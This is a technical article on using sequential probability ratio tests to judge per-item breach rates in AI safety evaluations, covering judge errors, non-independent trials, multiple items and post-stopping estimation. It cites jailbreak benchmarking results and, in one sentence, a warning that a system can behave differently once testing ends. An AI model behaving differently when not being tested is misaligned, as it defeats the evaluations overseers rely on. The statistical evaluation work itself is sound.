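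Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using Z-Statistics (SPRT-Z)*, measured the errors of a test with both batches and a cap. SPRT-z adapts Wald's test to online experiments, in which a company shows two versions of a product to two groups of users. The error targets were 5% for false alarms and 20% for missed effects, and the test counted any experiment that reached the cap as showing no effect. The cap was 1.6 to 1.8 times the fixed sample of about 7,500 users. For yes-or-no outcomes, with 2,500 simulated experiments per setting, the results were:

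| Users per batch | False alarms | Missed effects | Users saved when there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% | 21.9% | 39% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 20.7% | 34% |
| 2,500 | 2.0% | 17.0% | 25% |

Larger batches lowered the false-alarm rate but also removed roughly a third of the saving. With other kinds of data, error rates could exceed the target. When the two groups had the same average but very differently shaped distributions, the false-alarm rate reached 7.6%. This particular failure can't affect a single item in a safety evaluation, because the rate of a yes-or-no result determines its whole distribution. The error rates for such an item can also be calculated exactly instead of simulated.

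When a test reaches the cap undecided, defaulting to "no effect" is the cautious choice for a company deciding whether to launch a feature. That default is less suitable for a safety evaluation, because it would pass every unfinished item. In our example, with a cap of 93 trials, it raises missed breaches to 12.2%.

Ho and Thomas also report 46 real experiments at the software company Atlassian. The median experiment used 45.5% fewer users than its fixed plan, but ten used more, and one used 3.4 times as many. Nobody knows the true effects, so we can't tell from these experiments how often the verdicts were wrong.

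### When the budget is too small

Sometimes the cap is far below the number of trials any test would need. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculated that number for two simulated tasks in which language models control cooperating robots. The tests had to certify a system with the reference failure rate at least 95% of the time, and a system with a higher failure rate at most 0.625% of the time.

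| Reference failure rate | Trials available | Minimum average, higher rate 20 points above | Minimum average, higher rate 1 point above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 20 | 52 | 16,457 |
| 45% | 40 | 56 | 22,942 |

These minimums apply to every test, sequential or fixed, if trials are independent and the failure rate is constant. Wald's test would need roughly 59 and 63 trials on average for the 20-point gap. A better stopping rule therefore can't make 20 or 40 trials enough.

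If a test runs out of trials before certifying the system, Singh treats the result as unresolved, which seems right. Wald's error limits still hold for a verdict reached before the cap, but an undecided item has no such assurance in either direction. In our example, even an item with no breaches needs 27 trials to pass, so with a cap of 20 the evaluator could only fail items or leave them undecided.

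An evaluator who knows the budget is small can choose a wider indifference region before the first trial. With p1 at 25% instead of 15%, an item without breaches passes after 13 trials, and an item with a 5% breach rate takes about 20 trials on average, so most tests finish within a cap of 40. A verdict of "below" then rules out only breach rates of 25% or more. The verdict also applies only to the behaviour the evaluator observed, and Singh warns that a system can behave differently once testing ends.

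## When the judge errs or the trials are not independent

Wald's error limits depend on three assumptions: an item's breach rate stays the same throughout the test, the result of one trial does not affect another, and the judge records every breach and nothing else. The proof multiplies the probabilities of single trials, which is correct only under the first two assumptions. If only the third fails, the limits still hold for the rate at which the judge records breaches, but that rate may be far from the item's breach rate.

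### What the judge records

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The detection rate is the probability that it flags a trial that was a breach, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a clean one. (A false positive concerns one trial, while a false alarm is a wrong verdict on a whole item.) If p is the item's breach rate, the judge flags trials at an observed rate of

observed rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

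Suppose the judge detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 3% of the trials without one. An item with a true breach rate of 5% then has an observed rate of 0.045 + 0.0285, or 7.35%. For an item with a true rate of 15%, the observed rate is 0.135 + 0.0255, or 16.05%.

An evaluator who ignores this and tests 5% against 15% will flag about 24% of the items at the acceptable rate instead of 5%, neglecting overshoot. To avoid this, the evaluator can convert p0 and p1 into observed rates before the first trial and build the test from those. *Noisy but Valid* converts its single threshold with the same formula. The boundaries stay the same, but in the example a flagged trial then adds 0.781 to the score instead of 1.099, and an unflagged trial subtracts 0.099 instead of 0.111.

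The converted test meets its error targets again but needs more trials. Wald's equation gives these averages for an item at p0:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Observed rates for 5% and 15% | Expected trials at p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% and 15% | 52 |
| 90% | 0% | 4.5% and 13.5% | 59 |
| 100% | 3% | 7.85% and 17.55% | 67 |
| 90% | 3% | 7.35% and 16.05% | 78 |
| 90% | 15% | 18.75% and 26.25% | 170 |

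A judge that wrongly flags 3% of clean trials distorts the results more than one that misses a tenth of all breaches, because nearly all trials are clean and each is a chance for a false positive.

The last row shows why the conversion can't be skipped. With 15% false positives, an item that never breaches has an observed rate of 15%, so the unconverted test flags it about 95% of the time. Lowering both error targets to 0.5% makes the test run more trials and flag the same item 99.5% of the time. Conversion corrects this, with 170 trials per safe item, but it can't help if the judge's detection rate equals its false-positive rate, because p0 and p1 then have the same observed rate.

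Judge errors cause the most trouble when breaches are rare. With a p0 of 0.1% and a p1 of 1%, a judge with 90% detection and 3% false positives flags 3.09% of trials at p0 and 3.87% at p1. The expected number of trials at p0 rises from 393 with a perfect judge to about 3,000. False positives are an even bigger problem for the zero-failure plan, because a judge with only 1% false positives has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 299 clean trials and so failing a perfect item.

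### Estimating the judge's error rates

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's detection and false-positive rates from human-labelled responses. Suppose the judge flags six of 200 responses that people labelled clean. The estimated false-positive rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. If the true rate is 6%, the converted test will flag about 33% of items at the acceptable rate. If it is 1%, the test will miss about 12% of items at the unacceptable rate. Running more trials does little to help, because the error in the estimate affects every trial. Error targets of 0.5% require more trials but only reduce the 33% to 22%.

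*Noisy but Valid* handles the problem in a fixed-sample test by demanding a lower failure rate before it certifies a model. The extra margin depends on this variance, where d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate, and p the threshold:

p² · d(1 − d)/(labelled breaches) + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/(labelled clean responses)

With a 10% threshold, 100 labelled breaches and 200 labelled clean responses, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. The false-positive rate contributes over 90% of the variance, so the next labels should go to clean responses.

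The evaluator can make a sequential test conservative by using the highest plausible false-positive rate to convert p0 to an observed rate, and the lowest to convert p1. If we treat the 90% detection rate as known, an interval of 1% to 6% for the false-positive rate gives observed rates of 10.2% and 14.35%, and the test needs about 345 trials at p0. With 2,000 labelled clean responses and the same 3% estimate, the interval narrows to between 2.3% and 3.8%, and the test needs about 109 trials. The extra labelling would save money over 90 items unless a human label costs much more than a trial.

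The labelled responses should come from the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges distinguished right from wrong exam answers by two models, using the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This difference is 0.87 for the judge in our example. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. An evaluator who calibrated the judge on Qwen's answers and then tested Gemma would have converted the rates badly. On mathematics questions the gap was smaller, 0.52 against 0.40.

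Style alone can have this effect on safety judges. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as the style of a model's output could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. If our judge's detection rate fell from 90% to 66%, the converted test would miss about 31% of items at the unacceptable rate.

### How far judges disagree

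The choice of judge can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. For attacks in low-resource languages, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a model judge counted 4 (2.7%). For another kind of attack, the classifier counted none and the model judge counted 56, so neither was always stricter.

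Keyword matching only checks whether an answer lacks the usual refusal phrases. The researchers read the 50 answers selected from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. That explains much of the 96%, but the model judge's 2.7% could also be wrong, because nobody had checked the judge against human labels. Neither figure is a breach rate in our sense, because a request counted as a success if any of several answers did.

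*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%, although the paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups. Four other safety judges then scored a balanced selection of these outputs and did little better than chance on average. This overstates how badly they would do on ordinary trials, because the selection left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But it is still a reason to distrust judges on flagged trials, which are the ones that lead the test to classify an item as unsafe. On some behaviours the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so a second automated judge can't replace human labels.

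A judge can also disagree with itself. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small commercial models records of what AI agents had done, together with a written safety policy, and asked whether each record was safe. They measured how often the verdict flipped:

| What changed between two judgments | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (temperature 0) | 0.7% to 6.8% |
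| Policy reworded with the same meaning | 1.1% to 7.6% more than with no change |
| Strict policy replaced by a lenient one | 32% to 71% |

The figures for rewording average over three kinds of rewrite. A single kind produced an excess as high as 10.4% for one judge, and moving the exceptions to the front of the policy produced an excess of 9.1% for another. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips from rewording, though 6.3% of its verdicts flipped when nothing changed. Pairs of judges given the same records agreed on only 63% to 88% of them. An evaluator must therefore keep both the judge's instructions and its version the same throughout, since even a harmless-looking edit halfway through changes the detection and false-positive rates. The evaluator also needs a rule for handling unreadable verdicts. One of the four judges returned so many malformed replies that Weng and colleagues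 could use only 245 of its 300 records.

Random flips are a less serious problem than errors the judge makes every time. If the judge errs at random and independently on each trial, the two error rates already include those mistakes, and the converted test allows for them. The evaluator can also judge each response several times and take the majority. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that 11 votes usually gave the same verdict as 50 when two models compared pairs of answers. But a majority vote can't remove an error that the judge repeats every time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

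Persistent errors matter more here than in an overall average because each item gets its own verdict. Suppose a judge flags every clean response to two of 90 items and 0.8% of clean responses to the others. Its average false-positive rate is 3%, but if p0 and p1 are converted with that average, the two items will still fail however well the model behaves, so someone has to read their transcripts.

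### Results that repeat

If trials are not independent, the score counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a fault in the software records every result twice. Each breach then adds 2.197 and each clean trial subtracts 0.222, which has the same effect as leaving the steps alone and moving the boundaries from 2.944 to 1.472 on either side. Wald's approximation for each error becomes

1/(1 + √19) = 18.7%

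Calculated exactly, the error rates are about 13% for false alarms and 19% for missed breaches, compared with 3.4% and 4.8% when each result counts once. The only unusual thing the evaluator sees is that tests finish early.

Caching answers is worse. Some systems store the answer to a prompt and return it when the prompt is repeated, so the whole test rests on a single real trial. An item with a 15% breach rate gives a clean first answer 85% of the time, and 27 copies of that answer are enough to pass it, so the test misses 85% of such items. Reusing one random seed for every trial can have the same effect. A cache that stores only the model's processing of the prompt is harmless, because the model still draws a new answer each time.

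Deterministic decoding, at temperature 0, also repeats one answer if it works perfectly. If users will get the model with the same settings, one trial is enough to decide the item. If users will get randomly sampled answers, deterministic trials can't measure the breach rate they face, however many are run. In practice, answers can still vary at temperature 0, and Yagubyan lists the way a provider groups requests as one possible cause. Answers to requests sent together might then vary together, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that trials are independent because their answers differ.

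Shared conversation state links trials more loosely. If ten trials share one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers, and a refusal may make the next refusal more likely. Agents can leave behind files that change what the next run finds. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, give regenerated chat answers and tools that change over time as examples of dependence. They predict how many generations a prompt will take to produce its first unsafe answer. That number still makes sense when the generations depend on each other, while a single breach rate may not.

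### Changes during a run

A change in the breach rate can invalidate the test even when trials are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models partly because providers often update them without notice. Suppose an item has had 20 clean trials when an update raises its breach rate to 20%. It needs only seven more clean trials to pass, which happens 21% of the time. An item with a 20% breach rate from the start would pass 0.6% of the time. If the updated item passes, its "below" verdict will be based mostly on trials of a model no longer in service.

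Evaluators sometimes vary the prompt so that an item covers many phrasings of one request. The trials remain independent if each one uses a phrasing freshly drawn at random from the same collection. Suppose half the phrasings have a breach rate of 2% and half have 28%. Before the draw, every trial has a 15% chance of a breach whatever happened earlier, and the test measures this average rate. If the evaluator instead draws one phrasing and keeps it for the whole test, the verdict applies only to that phrasing.

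Running the phrasings in a fixed order can make the same test unreliable. If all the phrasings with a 2% breach rate come first, there is a 58% chance that the item has no breach in its first 27 trials and passes before any other phrasing is tried. Rotating through the phrasings does much less harm, because every stretch of trials then contains both kinds.

Choosing the next phrasing based on earlier results changes what the verdict means. An evaluator who favors phrasings that have already produced a breach will soon be testing mainly those with a 28% breach rate. If every phrasing had a breach rate of 5% or less, this search could not raise the false-alarm rate, because no trial would have more than a 5% chance of a breach. A verdict of "above" is therefore evidence that some phrasing exceeds 5%, but it no longer describes the average across phrasings. A verdict of "below" may mean only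 that the search failed to find such a phrasing. Some tests developed after Wald's remain valid under adaptive sampling, but the evaluator still has to say which rate they concern.

### Checks before and during the run

Most of these faults are easier to prevent than to detect. Each trial should start in a new session, with the memory empty, the agent's files restored and answer caching off. The log should record the model and judge versions, the full instructions, the settings and the time. Identical long answers at a normal temperature suggest caching, though short refusals may repeat by chance.

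The evaluator should also mix trials of different items in random order instead of finishing one item before starting the next. A change by the provider then affects many items at once, which makes it easier to notice. If the log shows a new version, every unfinished item should start again from a score of zero, not only the ones that look bad. Verdicts already reached apply to the old version.

Testing for dependence needs a pilot with a fixed number of trials. The results of a finished Wald test are unsuitable because the stopping rule shapes them. For example, every "above" verdict ends with a breach. Suppose a pilot of 200 trials contains 20 breaches. If the trials are independent, about two of those breaches should immediately follow another breach. Eight would be strong evidence of clustering, since chance alone would produce eight or more in fewer than one in 2,000 such pilots. A runs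 test similarly counts unbroken stretches of one result. Independent trials would give about 37 stretches here, but a pilot in which eight breaches immediately follow another would have only about 24.

Drift is easier to see on a control item whose breach rate the evaluator already roughly knows. Running a fixed batch of trials on that item each day and comparing the results can reveal a change in the model or the judge. To find out which changed, the evaluator can have the judge rescore a stored set of old responses. Small batches will catch only large changes. In 50 trials, a rise from 10% to 15% adds two or three breaches, which is within ordinary variation.

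Human review helps most on flagged trials. If a person reads every flagged trial and removes the false positives, the judge in our example behaves like one with 90% detection and no false positives, and an item at p0 needs 59 trials instead of 78. The judge flags 7.35% of trials, so the reviewer reads about four transcripts per item.

Reviewing clean verdicts is less efficient, because at a 5% breach rate only about one in 185 of them is a missed breach. A sample of 50 will usually contain none, so it is easier to estimate the detection rate by giving the judge responses that people have already confirmed as breaches. A sample of clean verdicts is still worth reading in case the judge has failed completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The usual correction,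 which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also uses, subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed rate and divides by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. When the observed rate is zero, as in that batch, the corrected rate can only be zero or less.

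## From verdicts on items to results for a whole test set

A safety evaluation usually runs Wald's test separately on dozens or hundreds of items. The evaluator needs a budget for the whole set and has many chances to reach a wrong verdict. Readers of the results often want a single figure for the set as well as a verdict on each item.

### How the trials spread over the items

The evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand which items are difficult. Every item follows the same stopping rule, so items with very low or very high breach rates finish early and the rest continue. Consider a set of 100 items with the usual settings, using Wald's approximations for the expected trials per item:

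| Items | Breach rate | Expected trials per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 27 | 1,890 |
| 10 | 5% | 52 | 520 |
| 10 | 9.2% | 71 | 710 |
| 10 | 50% | 6 | 60 |
| 100 | | | 3,180 |

The fixed-sample plan needs 90 trials per item, or 9,000 for all 100 items. Allowing for overshoot and whole numbers of breaches raises the sequential total to about 3,300 and the fixed-sample total to about 9,300, so the sequential test saves around 65% of trials with or without these allowances. If the evaluator runs one trial of every unfinished item in each round, only about 15 items are unfinished after round 27.

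The ten borderline items use 22% of the trials, although their verdicts are no better than chance. The ten worst items use only 2%.

The saving depends heavily on the mix of items. A set of 100 items that never breach needs 2,700 trials, while a set of 100 items that breach 9.2% of the time needs about 7,100, only 21% fewer than the fixed plan. Replacing a clean item with a borderline one adds about 44 trials.

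Breach rates do vary widely between items in practice. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran 159 harmful requests 10,000 times each, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Each attempt included a fresh version of the attack. For each combination they fitted a curve, called a Beta distribution, to the requests' success rates. Two of the fitted curves imply these shares of requests:

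| Attack and model | Below 5% | 5% to 15% | Above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned suffixes (ADV-LLM), GPT-4.1-mini | 49% | 10% | 41% |
| Random text changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 19% | 3% |

Different judges scored the two rows, so the attack and the model don't explain the whole difference. The curve fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations, and some of the others had too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. An evaluator can't safely copy the mix from one model to another when setting a budget. A pilot on a random sample of items gives a better estimate, if the average includes the long tests.

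### Wrong verdicts across many items

Suppose a test set has 200 items, each with a breach rate of 5%. With a false-alarm target of 5%, the evaluator should expect up to about ten false alarms. The exact false-alarm rate of 3.4% gives about seven, and the chance of none is about one in a thousand.

Most real test sets will produce fewer false alarms, because items well below the acceptable rate hardly ever cause one. In the 100-item example, the 70 items that never breach can't cause any, and the ten items at 5% together cause at most half a false alarm on average.

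The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to protect the whole set. It divides the error target by the number of items, so that the chance of even one false alarm in the set stays at about 5%. With 200 items, alpha becomes 0.025% and the upper boundary rises from 2.944 to

ln(0.95/0.00025) = ln 3,800 = 8.24

Seven breaches in a row add only 7.69 to the score, so an item now needs eight early breaches to fail instead of three.

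The evaluator can correct for missed breaches in the same way. The table shows what each correction does for 200 items, ignoring overshoot in the last two columns:

| Correction | Clean item passes on trial | Early breaches needed to fail | Expected trials at 5% | Expected trials at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 3 | 52 | 38 |
| False alarms only | 27 | 8 | 59 | 109 |
| Missed breaches only | 75 | 3 | 151 | 43 |
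| Both | 75 | 8 | 163 | 118 |

Correcting for false alarms adds almost no trials when most items are clean, but it makes borderline items more likely to pass. An item with a 9.2% breach rate passes about 73% of the time instead of 50%. Correcting for missed breaches makes every clean item run longer. If all 200 items are clean, the total rises from 5,400 trials to 15,000.

In a safety evaluation, correcting for missed breaches usually matters more than correcting for false alarms. A developer can check a few false alarms by reading transcripts, but nobody will look again at an unsafe item that passed. The full correction assumes the worst case, that all 200 items are unsafe. If only 20 have a breach rate of 15%, the uncorrected test misses about one of them on average. Whether that is tolerable depends on which behavior the missed item forbids.

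*Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) describes a less wasteful method, the sequential Holm procedure. It starts with the Bonferroni boundaries for both errors and relaxes them as verdicts come in. Once *a* items have passed, the next item needs only enough evidence for a missed-breach target of beta/(200 − *a*). As items fail, the false-alarm target relaxes in the same way.

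Suppose 140 of the 200 items have no breaches after 75 trials and pass together. The target for each of the remaining 60 items is then beta/60, which puts the lower boundary at −7.09 instead of −8.29. An item with one breach in its 75 trials has a score of −7.13, so it passes at once. Under the plain correction, it would have needed 86 trials.

The procedure compares items after the same number of trials, so the evaluator has to keep all unfinished items at the same trial count. Its error limits hold however strongly the items' results depend on each other, as they may when many prompts are variations on one request. Every item must still satisfy the assumptions of its own test.

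### Controlling the share of false alarms

With a large set, an evaluator may accept a few false alarms as long as most of the flagged items are unsafe. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among items with the verdict "above", counted as zero if no item gets that verdict. Suppose a set has 180 items at 5% and 20 at 15%. The uncorrected test gives about six false alarms and 19 correct verdicts of "above", so about a quarter of the flagged items are safe.

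One way to limit this share is to use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose mean is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. It is therefore rarely large under the null, so a large e-value is evidence against the null.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test fits this definition. For an item at 5%, each trial multiplies the ratio by 3 with probability 0.05 and by 0.85/0.95 with probability 0.95, so the average multiplier is

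0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.85/0.95 = 0.15 + 0.85 = 1

For an item below 5%, the average multiplier is less than 1. Stopping the test can't raise the mean ratio above its starting value of 1, just as quitting a fair game can't raise a gambler's expected money. We can check this for our boundaries if we ignore overshoot. An item at 5% finishes with a ratio of 19 in 5% of tests and 1/19 in the other 95%, so the mean is 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.

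Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, turned this property into a procedure called e-BH, after the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator ranks the items from the largest e-value to the smallest and looks for the largest number k such that

k-th largest e-value ≥ number of items/(k × target rate)

The evaluator then flags the k items with the highest ratios. With 200 items and a target false discovery rate of 5%, each flagged item needs a ratio of at least 4,000/k, which is 4,000 if one item is flagged and 400 if ten are. The false discovery rate stays at or below the target regardless of how the items depend on one another.

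Wald's usual upper boundary stops trials too early for this procedure. An item that fails after three straight breaches has a ratio of 27, which is enough only if at least 149 of the 200 items are flagged. Suspicious items therefore need to run longer. If about ten items are likely to be unsafe, an upper boundary of ln 400, or 5.99, is a reasonable starting point. An item then needs at least six early breaches to reach it.

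If fewer than ten items reach that point, the evaluator can give the leading items more trials. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee holds at any stopping time that depends on the data, even if earlier results determine which item gets the next trial.

Extra trials can also make the evaluator lose a result. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives an example with two hypotheses. At a 5% target, both count as discoveries if both ratios are at least 20. Suppose item A has a ratio of 25 and item B has 10. After more trials of both, A falls to 15 and B rises to 25, so the evaluator can flag neither. If the evaluator had left A alone at 25, both would now qualify.

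Tavyrikov and colleagues show that using each item's highest ratio so far is safe when the items are independent but can break the guarantee when they are not. In their counterexample, the false discovery rate was about 1.08 times the target. A correction called an adjuster restores the guarantee but greatly reduces the scores. One adjuster takes the square root of the highest ratio and subtracts 1, so a peak of 400 becomes 19. It is simpler to freeze each item's score when its test stops.

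e-BH is also cautious even without an adjuster. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that its false discovery rate is often far below the target in practice, which means that it misses discoveries it could have made.

The false discovery rate doesn't measure how many unsafe items pass. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) gives a method that also controls the false nondiscovery rate, which is the expected share of unsafe items among those that pass. The method needs only a sequential test for each item with known error probabilities. It holds both rates at their targets if the items are independent, and at slightly higher levels if they are not. A cap on the number of trials can make it impossible to control both rates.

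The second rate is a weak safeguard when most items are safe. In the set with 180 safe and 20 unsafe items, nine unsafe items could pass and still make up less than 5% of the passes. An evaluator who cares about each unsafe item should set a limit on missed breaches per item, or use the sequential Holm procedure, instead of relying on this share.

### Estimating a breach rate after the test has stopped

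Dividing breaches by trials once an item's test has stopped gives a biased estimate of the item's breach rate. A cluster of breaches ends the test before later trials can lower the observed rate, and a long run without breaches ends it before later breaches can appear.

For an item with a true breach rate of 50%, breaches divided by trials averages about 59%. This is because such an item usually fails within a few trials, and a failing test always ends on a breach.

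In 1946, Meyer Girshick, Frederick Mosteller and Leonard Savage published an estimator without this bias. The first trial of any item is a breach with probability p, so scoring it as 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise gives an unbiased but very crude estimate. Their estimator improves on it by using the final counts. It takes all the orders of results that could have led to the same final counts without stopping the test earlier, and calculates the share of them that begin with a breach:

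estimate = orders that begin with a breach/all possible orders

Suppose an item fails on trial 5 with its third breach. The last trial must be a breach, and the other two breaches can fall on any two of the first four trials, so there are six possible orders. Three of the six begin with a breach, so the estimate is 3/6, or 50%. Dividing breaches by trials would give 60%.

For items that pass, the correction raises the estimate instead of lowering it. An item with one breach passes on trial 38. The breach must have come within the first 27 trials, because otherwise the item would have passed at trial 27. That leaves 27 possible orders, only one of which begins with a breach, so the estimate is 1/27 (3.7%) instead of 1/38 (2.6%).

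For longer tests, a program can count the orders using the same trial-by-trial list that gives exact error rates. It runs through the list once from the start and once assuming the first trial was a breach. The method also works with a cap, as long as the evaluator set it beforehand.

The estimator is unbiased only when averaged over all the ways a test can end. An evaluator who publishes estimates only for the items that failed will still exaggerate their breach rates. An item with a true breach rate of 5% can fail only after unusually many breaches, so its estimate will be well above 5% whenever it fails.

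An estimate of zero needs particular care. An item with no breaches passes after 27 trials, and both methods estimate its rate as 0%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which 27 clean trials would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^27 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) = 10.5%

Stopping early doesn't affect this limit, because no other ending is as favourable as 27 clean trials, and the probability of that ending is still (1 − p)^27 under the stopping rule. So even a perfect record doesn't show with 95% confidence that the item's breach rate is below 10%. That would take 29 clean trials, and showing that it is below 5% would take 59. The verdict "below" is meant only to rule out rates of 15% or more. An evaluator who wants narrow limits on each rate needs a stopping rule designed for estimation.

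### Counting unsafe items and averaging over the set

The number of items that exceed the threshold and the average breach rate over the items are separate measures, and a set can do well on one and badly on the other. In the 100-item example, the average rate is 6.4%, below a 10% threshold, but ten items breach half the time.

The separate tests give only an approximate answer to the first question. In the example, the evaluator should expect 15 or 16 verdicts of "above", although only the ten items at 50% have a rate above 10%, because about half of the items at 9.2% also fail. The number of failed items therefore depends on both the model and where the evaluator put the indifference region.

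Dividing total breaches by total trials can give a misleading average. In the example, the expected result is about 121 breaches in 3,180 trials, or 3.8%, far below the true average of 6.4%. This is because borderline items contribute far more trials than their share of the set, while the worst items contribute very few because they fail quickly.

To estimate the average over items, the evaluator should calculate the Girshick–Mosteller–Savage estimate for every item, including undecided ones, and weight all items equally. A rougher alternative is to use only the first three trials of every item. No test can stop before its third trial, so these form an ordinary fixed sample of 300 trials.

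If only the average matters, the evaluator can replace the separate tests with a single Wald test, drawing an item at random from the whole set for each trial. As with randomly drawn phrasings of one request, the test then measures the average rate, here 6.4%. It stops after about 63 trials on average, compared with 3,180 for the separate tests, and returns "below" about 86% of the time. Its verdict doesn't apply to individual items, so it would usually pass the set without identifying any of the ten items that breach half the time.

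The evaluator must draw the items at random, with replacement, because a fixed order is as unreliable here as it is for phrasings. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found a related problem when comparing models on a fixed set of questions. In simulations, methods that treat the questions as independent, interchangeable draws could declare one model better when the two were about equal on average but did well on different questions. Their method repeats the complete set, tests the average over it, and leaves a pair of models "unresolved" if the evidence is too weak.

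Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, measured how much separate guarantees can cost. The study reused stored answers to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, to see how soon a sequential method could show that Llama-3-70B-Instruct was better than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. One method drew questions from all subjects into a single running confidence interval for the average difference. The other kept a separate interval for each subject and combined the 57 intervals. Each evaluation ran both models on the same question, and Hait used three ways of weighting the subjects:

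| Weighting | Median evaluations, one pooled interval | Median evaluations, 57 intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects equal | 305 | 30,385 |
| By number of questions | 305 | 23,985 |
| Extra weight on science and mathematics | 305 | 27,585 |

The nearly hundredfold difference is not a general rule. Hait points out that using 57 separate intervals is a deliberately cautious way to test one average, and that other methods can treat the subjects separately with less data. The test also replayed stored results from two models chosen after their scores were known. But the reason for needing more data applies to safety evaluations too, because a guarantee about every part of a test set requires enough evidence about each part. In Hait's data the same model was ahead in all 57 subjects, so there were no reversals behind the average, but a safety evaluator can't assume similar consistency across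 prompts.

An average also depends on its weights. Equal weights give 6.4% in the 100-item example. If the ten worst prompts account for only 1% of what users send, and the other 90 share the rest equally, the average falls to about 2%. Hait recommends fixing the weights before collecting data and, when only the weighted average matters, drawing items in proportion to their weights. When serious requests are rare, weighting by use may hide the items the evaluation was meant to find, so the evaluator may need separate verdicts even if an average is enough for the headline result.

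### What to report

A reader can't interpret "85 of 100 items passed" without knowing which rates the test compared. The table lists what a report should state, with invented results for a set like the one above:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | A verdict on each item, plus an average over the set |
| Acceptable and unacceptable rates | 5% and 15% |
| Error targets | 5% each per item, with no correction for 100 items |
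| Cap | 150 trials, after which the item is undecided |
| Judge | Version, instructions, and estimated detection and false-positive rates |
| Verdicts | 84 below, 15 above, 1 undecided |
| Trials used | 3,240 in all, between 3 and 150 per item |
| Average breach rate | 6.1%, with equal weights and the Girshick–Mosteller–Savage estimator |

The report should also say whether the evaluator chose these settings before the first trial and list any items whose tests had to restart. It can include a small file with the number of breaches and trials for each item. Readers who also have the stopping rule can then recalculate the estimates, apply their own weights and see which items passed with no breaches and which passed only after a long test.

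## Stopping rules that estimate a rate or permit stopping at any time

Wald's test suits an evaluator who wants a verdict on each item and can specify p0 and p1 before the first trial. Some evaluators would rather know the breach rate, or how many items exceed a limit. Others can't predict when they will have to stop. Statisticians have stopping rules for all these cases, and researchers have recently begun to adapt them to LLM evaluation.

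### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A precision rule stops trials once the uncertainty about a rate is small enough. In August 2026, AISI published optstop, a Python library that applies such a rule to LLM evaluations. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how it works.

The rule is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible rates before any results are in, and each batch of results updates that distribution to give a posterior. A 97% credible interval is a range that contains 97% of the posterior probability. Sampling stops once this interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chooses. A width of 5 percentage points corresponds to a margin of 2.5 points either way. A fallback rule ends sampling if the interval stops shrinking noticeably before it reaches the chosen width.

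Optstop applies this rule to single items and to groups of items, such as all the questions in one task. It stops sampling a whole group once the interval for the group's average is narrow enough.

For a single item, a precision rule spends its trials very differently from Wald's test. The table uses a 97% interval 10 percentage points wide and a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start:

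| True breach rate | Trials for the precision rule, roughly | Expected trials for Wald's test, ignoring overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 27 |
| 5% | 100 | 52 |
| 9.2% | 160 | 71 |
| 15% | 240 | 38 |
| 50% | 470 | 6 |

The precision rule needs the most trials when an item's breach rate is 50%, because results vary most from trial to trial at that rate. A handful of trials is enough to show that such an item is unacceptable. The remaining trials, more than 450 of them, are needed only if the evaluator wants to report that the rate is 50% and not 40%.

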